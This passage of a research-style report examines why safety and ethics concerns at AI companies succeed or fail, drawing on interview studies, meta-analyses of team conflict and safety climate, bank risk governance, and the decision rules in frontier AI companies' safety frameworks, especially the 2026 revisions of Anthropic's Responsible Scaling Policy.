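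Next she has to put the concern in terms the business cares about. Kate, another person Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offers to help them make a better product. Others argue that problems are cheaper to fix before launch, or ask what would happen if an investigative journalist found out. One machine-learning researcher told Widder and colleagues that he feared his project, which identified people from photographs, would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and they switched to the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person.

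This tactic can work, but it changes what the company has agreed to. Those managers had accepted an argument about staffing, so they might return to the original project once they had hired more people. Similarly, if the tester says that wrong answers drive customers away, the bank has a reason to fix them only as far as the lost business justifies, and customers with poor English may not bring in much business.

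Managers may ask for proof that a safeguard would benefit the company. James, an intern at a company that made money from user engagement, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He told Ali and colleagues that he never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

Even modest proof can take longer than the schedule allows. Suppose the chatbot is wrong in 2% of ordinary conversations and in 4% of those with customers whose English is poor. The tester needs about 1,140 conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At three minutes each, reading them all would take her 114 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. She can't finish before the launch if her manager won't release her from other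 duties until she has proof.

Numbers can be persuasive even when they mean little. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), based on 75 interviews with technologists, found that some ethics work gained legitimacy by relying on automation and measurement. When one ethics worker recommended fairness-testing software, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, though often no law or accepted standard sets one. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran all the fairness measures in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

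If a tester gets the evidence, the product manager decides whether there is time to act on it. According to Ali and colleagues, product managers usually controlled time and resources, while senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a correction might require new data. People who saw a product at the design stage could change its direction with much less argument.

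Performance targets also make the tester's job harder. A team judged on revenue or user numbers may fear that any correction will make its model less accurate. Dave often heard this fear but did not find that his suggestions made models worse. An engineer who delays the launch to fix the chatbot may also miss the targets her promotion depends on.

The manager might promise to fix the problem in the next version. But technology companies often reorganize their teams, and James had three bosses in three months. If the bank moves the manager before work on the next version begins, the tester may have to start over with someone who has never heard of the problem.

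Participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) felt exhausted and discouraged after colleagues repeatedly put off their fairness concerns or called them impractical. One interviewee, Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and saw no protection for himself if he reported it. Engineers told Widder and colleagues that savings or family support made it easier to object, while dependants or a work visa made it harder, so whether a fault gets reported can depend on the finances of the person who finds it. Some also found it harder to object to a friendly boss.

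### Sharing a view or dividing the work

A company can try to prevent these problems by setting up a specialist team with its own procedures. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" is responsible AI), observed a technology company that had done so. They sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions between April and November 2023, and they also interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists.

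Many of the data scientists treated the governance team's templates, step-by-step instructions and training as paperwork. One filled in only the section on data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed the templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team was invited to.

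This company had divided the work without getting people to share a view. The governance team asked about harm and the data scientists filled in the answers, so everyone could do their part without looking hard for harm. A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva defended a similar division. He said he had never needed his company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards and the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms.

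Dividing the work can also weaken red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it. More than half had under a year's experience. The researchers found that organisational resistance and inertia made the testing less effective, and that some risks to vulnerable users stayed hidden until after release. They recommend research on how people actually use a product, and red teaming throughout its development, not only at the end.

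Companies can act on a safety concern quickly when people there already share it. An engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues described a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes. Everyone at the firm was already anxious about the simulations after several well-publicised crane accidents, so the firm investigated at once and traced the error to a mistake in data entry. Nobody had to argue that safety mattered, though it also helped that the fault was easy to fix. None of these studies measured whether teams with a shared view release safer products.

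Interviews with AI researchers, including some at frontier companies, suggest that people can share a worry without agreeing on what to do about it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that can do AI research themselves. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 considered such systems one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

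All the participants at frontier companies described regular internal discussions of this prospect, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like a crackpot. Participants generally said their colleagues thought much as they did. Some pointed out that "deep believers" are the ones who leave universities for frontier companies, which is what the model of hiring by shared belief would predict.

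Participants disagreed about timelines and about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response if an AI system crosses them. One argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about. Another said that a limit would block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report that found workers at leading AI companies were seriously worried about the safety of their work. Leaders find it easier to discuss future dangers openly than to accept a delay, so an executive can talk freely about what AI may do in five years and still rush the tests on this month's model. Field and colleagues did not trace any particular concern to a release decision, so their interviews can't show how often this happens.

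### Authority or belief

Many ethics staff think they fail because they lack authority, not because their colleagues disagree with them. Those who spoke to Ali and colleagues found most product teams agreeable, but one former engineer said sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company, and several wanted people at many levels to have a veto that nobody could overrule.

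Four cases from Widder and colleagues help to test this explanation.

| Concern | Did the person in charge accept it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An app would track workers through their own phones | Yes, but he thought the fix was too much work | The engineer resigned, and the client cancelled the project |
| Rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people insurance | No | A manager threatened to fire the engineer, who quit |
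| A virtual-reality product might exclude some users | No, because "nobody asked for it" | The company did not pursue the idea |
| A rushed update to hospital software could endanger patients | Unclear | The engineer refused to do the work, and managers reconsidered the update |

The tracking app case is the best evidence for the authority explanation. The manager agreed that the app invaded people's privacy, and the engineer had designed a version that stopped tracking them when they left the site. If the engineer had been able to insist on that version, it would have solved the problem. But the two may still have disagreed about how serious the harm was, since the manager evidently did not think it justified the work. In the insurance case, the client rejected the concern and the engineer also lacked power, so either disagreement or lack of authority could explain the outcome.

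The history of the field better supports the authority explanation. If ignorance were the main obstacle, complaints that responsible-AI work was a low priority should have faded as awareness grew, but Deng and colleagues found them in papers from 2019 through 2025. They also report that leaders often resisted this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Still, someone can be aware of a problem without believing it is worth delaying a launch for.

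The strongest counterevidence comes from the data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed. Nobody had overruled them, and they had the forms and instructions, but they thought the risks did not apply to their work.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to change that belief. They used language models to write short stories about surprising and severe harms from the kind of system a participant worked on. In one, maintenance software detects that hardly anyone uses a particular lift and delays its repairs, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read plainer ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm, although they had no more authority than before. The researchers did not follow participants back to work, so the study doesn't show whether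 they would have had time to fix what they found.

The choice of interviewees also affects which explanation looks stronger. Suppose a company's products have 100 serious faults, of which staff report 40 and managers fix 10. The people who made the reports can tell an interviewer about 30 unfixed faults, all due to managers who didn't act. But 60 of the 90 unfixed faults never reached a manager, because nobody noticed them or thought them worth mentioning. Ali and colleagues and Widder and colleagues mostly interviewed people who had seen a problem, whereas Nahar and colleagues watched people who weren't looking for one.

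The interviews suggest that once someone has raised a concern and pressed it, the usual obstacle is that other people control the time and money. They don't establish that most failures come from a lack of authority. Giving an ethics team a veto would probably stop some bad launches, but the team could use it only on faults that somebody had found.

### Who agrees to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 (about 14%) gave an interview. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to recruit 25 participants, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those 25 declined to be recorded. The companies with the strictest secrecy rules are therefore likely to be the least represented. Staff who were content with how a dispute ended also have less reason to volunteer, particularly for a study that asks about ethical concerns.

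*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes employers and job titles only in general terms, because readers could otherwise identify interviewees in a small field. This makes it hard for others to check an account against company records or to tell whether two interviewees are describing the same dispute. Direct observation would help, but only three of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it. Experts consulted for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) named time, funding and access to participants as the main barriers to research with people.

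The interviews include almost none of the executives who overruled concerns. Siva, one of the few senior managers interviewed, denied that any such concern had ever come up. An executive might say that the concern was mistaken, that another team had already dealt with it, or that the money went to a more serious danger. Interviewers have seldom been able to find out whether such answers are true or are excuses, or whether a concern that managers dropped later proved right. Researchers could interview both the person who raised a concern and the manager who decided against it, and ask each what they had believed at the time. They would learn more about authority and belief this way than from another 25 interviews with ethics staff.

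## Statistical studies from other industries

In industries older than AI, researchers can count some results of a company's decisions, such as unsafe acts in a factory or bad loans at a bank. They can check whether companies where people agree, speak up or listen to a risk officer do better than others.

Most results in these studies are correlations, which range from −1 to 1. If two measures both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2, a team above the midpoint on one has a 56% chance of being above the midpoint on the other, compared with 50% if the measures are unrelated. Several of the figures come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The meta-analyses of conflict and strategy raise the correlations somewhat to correct for measurement error.

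### What teams argue about

Researchers sort team conflict by subject. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work, such as whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Process conflict is about who does what and how, such as whether a researcher's team or the product team should run the tests. Relationship conflict is personal, as when the product head thinks the researcher is an alarmist and she thinks he is reckless.

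De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, found across 30 studies that teams with more task conflict or more relationship conflict performed worse, by about the same amount for each kind. Management textbooks had taught by 2000 that task conflict helps teams and relationship conflict hurts them. In 2012, de Wit, Greer and Jehn analyzed 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found almost no relationship, on average, between task conflict and performance. These results also appear in de Wit (2013), *The paradox of intragroup conflict*. Yuan, Yin and Sun have since analyzed 268 samples in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*. The table gives the average correlation with team performance.

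| Type of conflict | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Process | Not studied separately | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Relationship | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

A correlation of −0.23 means a team with more task conflict than most has about a 43% chance of performing better than most. At −0.01, the chance is almost 50%.

When the second team of researchers reran their analysis on only the older studies, they got much the same pattern as De Dreu and Weingart, so the difference in results was not simply due to how they classified the studies. The newer studies covered different groups. Only five of the older ones looked at teams whose main job was making decisions, while the enlarged collection had 23. Among top management teams, the correlation between task conflict and performance was 0.09, compared with −0.21 for teams lower down.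 Task conflict also looked less harmful when researchers measured financial results or the quality of decisions than when they used a general rating of the team.

Both meta-analyses found that task conflict did more damage where it went together with personal conflict. In De Dreu and Weingart's data, the correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.35 where the two kinds of conflict were closely linked and −0.10 where they were not. The average correlation can be near zero even when settings differ widely. De Wit estimates that the true correlation is between −0.38 and 0.36 in 90% of settings.

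The advantage of top teams may not be real, since Yuan and colleagues looked for it again and did not find it. Their average for decision quality was 0.19, but it came from eight samples and had a 95% interval of −0.29 to 0.67. A chief executive can't assume that seniority makes people argue productively.

None of these studies assigned conflict to teams at random. Researchers asked members how often they disagreed and compared the answers with performance, so some of the correlation could arise because failing teams argue more, as De Dreu and Weingart suspected. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.03 between task conflict and performance measured later, compared with −0.17 when both were measured at once. This difference mostly disappeared when they controlled for other features of the studies. The correlation was also more negative when members rated their own team's performance,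 perhaps because people who are fed up with their colleagues rate everything about the team poorly.

These results seem to contradict the laboratory experiments in which groups chose better when their members started with different opinions. But the experimenters varied what people believed before a meeting, while the surveys measured how much conflict people had noticed, often over months. A researcher who changes the product head's mind in an hour might report hardly any conflict, but two colleagues who have the same argument at every launch would report a lot, even though they might have learned nothing new since the first one.

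Process and relationship conflict were associated with worse performance in every meta-analysis that examined them, which is the more useful finding for an AI company. Yuan and colleagues also looked at status conflict, meaning struggles over rank within a team, and found a correlation of −0.38 with performance, though from only 15 samples. If nobody knows who decides on a launch, an argument about the model can easily become an argument about rank. Settling beforehand who decides might let people disagree about the evidence with less harm to performance.

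The performance measures in these studies are poorly suited to safety work because they mostly record whether a team produced good work, made money or satisfied its supervisor. Suppose two teams have the same flaw in their products, and one of them argues about it, delays for six weeks and fixes it. That team will probably get the lower score unless the flaw in the other product hurts someone while the researchers are still measuring.

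### Agreement on strategy

Research on strategic consensus examines whether companies do better when their managers share an understanding of the company's goals and priorities. *To agree or not to agree?* (Kellermanns, Walter and colleagues, 2011) combined 23 samples covering 2,089 management teams and found an average correlation of 0.22 between this shared understanding and company performance. At that correlation, a company whose managers agree more than most would have a 57% chance of performing better than most.

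The relationship was 0.33 in stable markets but only 0.07 in fast-changing ones, where the 95% interval included zero. Kellermanns and colleagues suggest that agreement helps managers carry out a plan efficiently but makes them slower to notice that they need a new one. Frontier AI companies are in a fast-changing market, since rivals can overtake them within months. A hospital or an insurer adopting an ordinary AI product may be closer to the stable case.

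What managers agreed on also seemed to matter. The correlation was 0.34 for agreement on priorities, such as whether quality comes before cost, and 0.06 for agreement on specific goals and how to reach them. Kellermanns and colleagues add that agreement is unlikely to help if managers can agree only on minor things. At an AI company, for example, everyone might agree that safety reports should follow a standard template but disagree about whether a bad report should stop a launch.

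Success might produce agreement as well as result from it, because managers of a profitable company have less to argue about and little reason to question the plan. The correlation was also weaker with objective measures such as sales growth (0.18, with an interval that included zero) than when managers judged their own company's performance (0.32). Bragaw and Misangyi (2020) list studies with positive, negative and null results and argue that researchers have never defined strategic consensus clearly enough to know whether they are all measuring the same thing.

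Even if consensus reliably helped, that would not be a reason to discourage argument before a decision. In *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018) point out that research on consensus is mainly about carrying out a strategy managers have already chosen, so dissent is not simply the opposite of consensus. The researcher and the product head could argue hard about which test results should stop a launch, then make sure everyone understands the rule they settled on.

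These studies also measured whether managers agreed, not whether they complied. The correlation of 0.22 therefore doesn't show that managers who disagree and commit, as Amazon asks them to, help a company as much as managers who believe in the plan.

### Agreement about how much safety counts

Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much priority safety gets at their workplace. Griffin and Curcuruto distinguish this from employees' own attitudes to safety, such as fatalism or scepticism. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can still report accurately that her managers cancel launches over failed tests, so people with very different risk timelines can agree about their company's safety climate.

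Researchers measure the level and strength of a team's safety climate. The level is how high a priority people think safety has, and the strength is how closely their answers agree. Suppose five testers rate, from 1 to 5, how far their manager puts safety ahead of launch dates. If all five answer 2, the level is low and the agreement is perfect. If another team answers 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the level is higher, at 4, but the agreement is weaker.

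It is better to have the second team check a dangerous model. Everyone in the first team has learned that the manager rewards speed, so nobody runs an extra test that would delay the launch. If they agreed a little less about what the manager rewards, one of them might think the test was worth trying.

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, studied both measures among 3,952 production workers in 401 groups at 36 factories. To assess how safely the workers behaved without relying on their own accounts, observers made seven randomly timed visits to each group over the three months after the questionnaire. A safety inspector also audited each factory for hazards such as fire and toxic materials.

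| | Correlation with climate level | Correlation with climate strength |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's audit score | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Group's observed safe behaviour | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Even these small correlations for agreement may overstate its contribution, because groups that rated safety highly also tended to agree more (a correlation of 0.32). Controlling for how highly groups rated safety reduces the correlation between a group's agreement and its safe behaviour from 0.14 to about 0.02. For factories, the corresponding correlation falls from 0.12 to about −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 36 factories.

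Agreement could still matter by strengthening the effect of the level of safety climate, making groups with a good climate safer and groups with a bad one more dangerous. These two effects would partly cancel out in a simple correlation. Either way, a company that tries to unite its staff around a view of safety needs to examine that view first. Zohar and Luria note that supervisors who mainly reward speed also create shared expectations, which lead to unsafe work.

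Workers form these expectations from what managers do when safety conflicts with another goal. Zohar and Luria give the example of a supervisor who tells workers to ignore certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind. A factory's overall safety climate was linked to workers' behaviour only through the climate in their own work group. At an AI company, a chief executive's statement about safety may have little effect on a tester whose team leader shortens the tests before every launch.

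Team leaders can also make their group's climate better than company policy would suggest. *Group Leaders as Gatekeepers*, a later study by Zohar and Luria, found that where a company's overall climate was poor, groups with inspiring leaders had a better one. A company-wide average can therefore hide a few careful teams, and those teams may depend on a leader who could leave.

Measuring behaviour after the questionnaire makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the behaviour caused the answers. A factory that was already safe would probably score well on both measures. In the meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted a company's safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen a colleague get hurt revise their opinion of how much the company cares.

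That source of correction is missing for the worst harms from AI, because nobody at the company has lived through one. Staff may go on believing that managers put safety first until a serious conflict with a launch date shows otherwise. The factory audits also covered hazards that inspectors already knew how to recognise. A good safety climate at an AI company would probably mean that people run the required tests, but the tests might still miss a danger nobody has thought of.

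### Speaking up

The junior tester who kept quiet about an alarming trial lacked psychological safety, the belief that one can raise problems without being punished. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. People who felt safer speaking up tended to share more information, learn more from one another and perform better.

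De Dreu and Weingart suggest that task conflict can help a team only if its members have high trust and psychological safety. That would explain the release meeting. If the researcher expects a disagreement to damage her career, she will raise only the objections she is sure of, and the group won't hear the doubtful ones that someone else could have confirmed.

Again, cause and effect could run both ways. Teams find it easier to be tolerant after a success, and people who perform well have less to fear from admitting a mistake. When the same people report both whether they feel safe and how well they perform, a good mood can raise both scores. The direct evidence that people who feel safe share more is stronger than the evidence that sharing more prevents disasters.

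Counting reported mistakes can make a safer team look worse. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected errors in units with better leadership and working relationships. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report and discuss errors.

Suppose one team at an AI company makes 20 serious mistakes in a year and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25%. The first team has 16 reports and the second has 10, so a manager who judges them by their reports will praise the more dangerous team. If bonuses depend on the number of reported incidents, the first team also has a reason to report fewer of its mistakes.

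This finding probably applies to AI better than most, since it depends on how people respond to blame and not on the technology. To use it, a company needs a way of finding mistakes besides its teams' own reports. It could have outsiders search a random sample of each team's test records for faults, then check what share of those faults the team had already reported. If both the number of reports and that share rise, that is a good sign.

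### How managers think about risk

Even if staff report everything they find, an executive has to weigh it. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, drew on interviews with 50 US and Israeli executives and on research with 509 executives in Canada and the US. The executives mostly thought about how bad the worst outcomes could be and paid much less attention to how likely they were, whereas in theories of rational choice people weigh each possible outcome by its probability. Many also resisted reducing risk to a single number.

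They distinguished taking risks from gambling because they believed skill and effort could improve the odds after a decision. The product head's plan to launch on time and fix problems as they appear follows the same logic. The plan is sensible for a bank chatbot that sometimes misquotes an interest rate, since the bank can correct the answers next week, but it doesn't work for stolen model weights, which nobody can take back.

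March and Shapira also write that managers below a target tend to take bigger chances to reach it, while those comfortably above it protect what they have. A chief executive could therefore become more willing to launch a model after a rival pulls ahead, without learning anything new about it.

This evidence covers how executives think and what they say, and doesn't connect their attitudes to later losses. It is also nearly 40 years old. But it suggests a difficulty with setting risk tolerance as a probability, as Campos and colleagues recommend. Executives who pay little attention to probabilities may treat a one in 1,000 chance and a one in 10,000 chance of the same disaster as equally remote, although the first carries ten times the expected harm. If they approve a limit without appreciating that difference, they may not keep to it when it delays a product.

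### Risk officers with power

Banks offer a test of whether giving risk managers authority helps. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks).

Much of the index measured the standing of the chief risk officer. It recorded whether the bank had one, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and the ratio of their pay to the chief executive's. The index also covered the board's risk committee, including whether its members had experience in finance and how often it met.

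During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher profits and share returns, and smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses the next.

The time order helps, but a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans for other reasons. Suppose that 30 of 40 cautious banks have powerful risk officers, as do 10 of 40 aggressive banks. Suppose also that 10% of the cautious banks and 40% of the aggressive ones get into serious trouble, whether or not they have a powerful risk officer. Seven of the 40 banks with powerful officers would then get into trouble, compared with 13 of the 40 without, even though the officers made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for many differences between banks,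 but no statistical adjustment is certain to capture something as vague as caution.

The case for a similar post at an AI company is still fairly good. In both industries, people can earn a lot now from risks whose harms appear later, and junior staff who object are easy to ignore. In formal models, a second reviewer can stop many bad launches, and the banking evidence is at least consistent with strong reviewers benefiting real companies.

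A bank's risk officer, however, can use decades of defaults to show what happened to lenders who made similar loans. A risk officer at a frontier AI company would have test results and forecasts, both of which the product head could dispute. High pay and a seat among the executives might get the officer a hearing, but they wouldn't provide that kind of historical evidence. The index also didn't measure whether risk officers could veto a deal, so it can't show whether a veto would work better than influence.

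### Too few companies to count

To repeat these studies with AI companies, a researcher would need about 160 companies for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, the average for strategic consensus, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the much larger correlation between safety climate and audit scores would take about 35. METR's list of companies with published safety frameworks had 12 names, and a study of that size would reliably detect only correlations above about 0.73.

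Following the same AI companies for longer would help less than it did with banks. Ellul and Yerramilli used 16 years of records from an industry whose basic products changed slowly, but a frontier AI company may replace its main model several times in two years.

There are far more teams than companies, so comparing teams would be more practical, and Zohar and Luria did this with 401 groups. Instead of accidents, researchers could record how many planned tests each team finished before a launch, or how long a reported fault stayed open. Observers should collect these figures themselves, because a team under pressure may describe its unfinished tests as unnecessary.

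A company could also test the direction of causation, which none of these studies could do. If it plans to give safety reviewers the power to delay launches, it could introduce the change in a randomly chosen half of its product teams first and compare them with the rest for a year. Any difference larger than chance would then be due to the reviewers' new power, rather than to more cautious teams having asked for it. This would work best for ordinary products with many small releases. It would not work for a frontier model that the company launches only once, because there would be no comparison group.

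## What company rules do with disagreement

There are too few frontier AI companies for statistical analysis, but their safety frameworks are public. If the four people arguing over the launch consulted one of these frameworks, they would need to know who judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, who can stop the release, who can overrule that person, and what to do if the tests are inconclusive.

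### Who decides

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether its assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic had promised to tell both before releasing a model.

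Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

The table adds Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It draws on framework passages that METR collected in December 2025 and on criticisms in the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

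| Company | What happens at a threshold | Who decides, and who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company explains publicly whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk, and promises delay only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Trust must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose |
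| OpenAI | At a "High" level of capability, no release until safeguards are sufficient. At a "Critical" level, safeguards during development too | The leadership decides, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A board committee oversees it |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" mark the point where a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body could halt a release independently of executives |
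| Meta | Development stops if the risk is critical and Meta cannot mitigate it | The Future of Life Institute called for a way to audit the framework |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision |

Meta's rule is less strict than it looks. It applies only when a model "is assessed to have reached" the critical threshold, which leaves open who does the assessing, and only if Meta can't mitigate the risk. The product head, who trusts the filter, would say Meta can mitigate it, and the security lead would say it can't. Their dispute over this safeguard could therefore decide whether the rule applies.

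Anthropic's policy has a similar gap, with no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Both review and approve the report, so either could presumably withhold approval. The officer also oversees the policy, interprets unclear wording and receives reports of possible breaches. Fama and Jensen argued for separating the approval of decisions from their execution, but the officer's role combines parts of both.

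The officer's power to interpret the policy matters most when competition is a reason for going ahead. One such argument is that Anthropic adds little to the risks rivals already pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The chief executive at the imagined meeting makes an argument of this sort, but if the officer decides that it plays only a minor role, the directors learn of the decision without voting on it.

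### What happens to an objection

Anthropic asks staff for feedback on weaknesses and gaps in each draft Risk Report. Under its rules, that feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the officer, then to the board and the Trust. If the researcher wrote that the long exercises were unfinished, the directors would receive her comment even if the chief executive had rejected it. The policy doesn't require him to answer the comment or Anthropic to publish it.

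The February 2026 version required "separate internal reviewers" to provide this feedback. The July version requires only that Anthropic ask for it, and adds that the company may use it to improve the report. An open request could reach more people, including junior testers nobody would have appointed as reviewers. But the new wording no longer guarantees the independent second opinion that Sah and Stiglitz's model supports.

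Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously. They can choose to send the report to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it finds unsubstantiated. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

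This channel is only for reporting breaches, so an employee who thinks a decision followed the policy but was still dangerous can't use it to raise that concern. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic also promised routes for raising any issue related to the policy, including the overall risk from its models. The governance rules of July 2026 don't repeat that promise.

Anthropic's rules require it to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. In February, Anthropic had promised to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary security clearance. It says it narrowed the promise because some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. Other staff with that clearance still get a version with minimal cuts.

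Any such route also depends on the teams that supply its evidence. OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. One argument for doing so is that people can file warnings with a central risk team without acting on them. But interviews with ethics staff suggest that a concern easily ends up with nobody responsible for it when a company reorganises. The Safety Advisory Group can keep the same formal role while the people who supply its evidence move elsewhere.

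### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy, the May 2025 version, required the company to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3.

If those safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also have to pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

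Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, to publish the Risk Reports, and to maintain a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". The more demanding measures, such as securing model weights against well-resourced attackers, became recommendations for the industry.

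A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

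Neither promise would help the researcher. "Highly capable" refers to a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, so a model that could only guide someone through making a biological weapon doesn't qualify. She could insist on the ASL-3 protections, but not on a delay beyond them. Even for a highly capable model, both promises lapse if one careless rival is close behind. They also lapse if Anthropic is uncertain what rivals are doing, which frees it from having to delay, whereas uncertainty about a model led to more safeguards under the old policy. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

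The thresholds for AI research also changed. In May 2025 there were two, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. The February version kept only the higher one, which it defined as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year.

By July, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Progress that held steady only because AI tools offset a slowdown elsewhere would not count. Anthropic acknowledges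 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February revision also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyberattacks, without explanation. Anthropic still restricted its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability, so the list of thresholds was a poor guide to what the company would do.

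### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's main argument for the revision was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while careless rivals continued, it argued, the rivals would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but these results don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result makes a weak case for acting, especially when the political climate favours growth over regulation.

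The safeguards Anthropic had planned for more capable models were also too demanding for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". It could have made compliance easy by defining the safeguards loosely, but thought this would undermine the intent of the policy.

Williams and Freund report another reason for the revision. The policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky, an early advocate of conditional commitments, led the revision.

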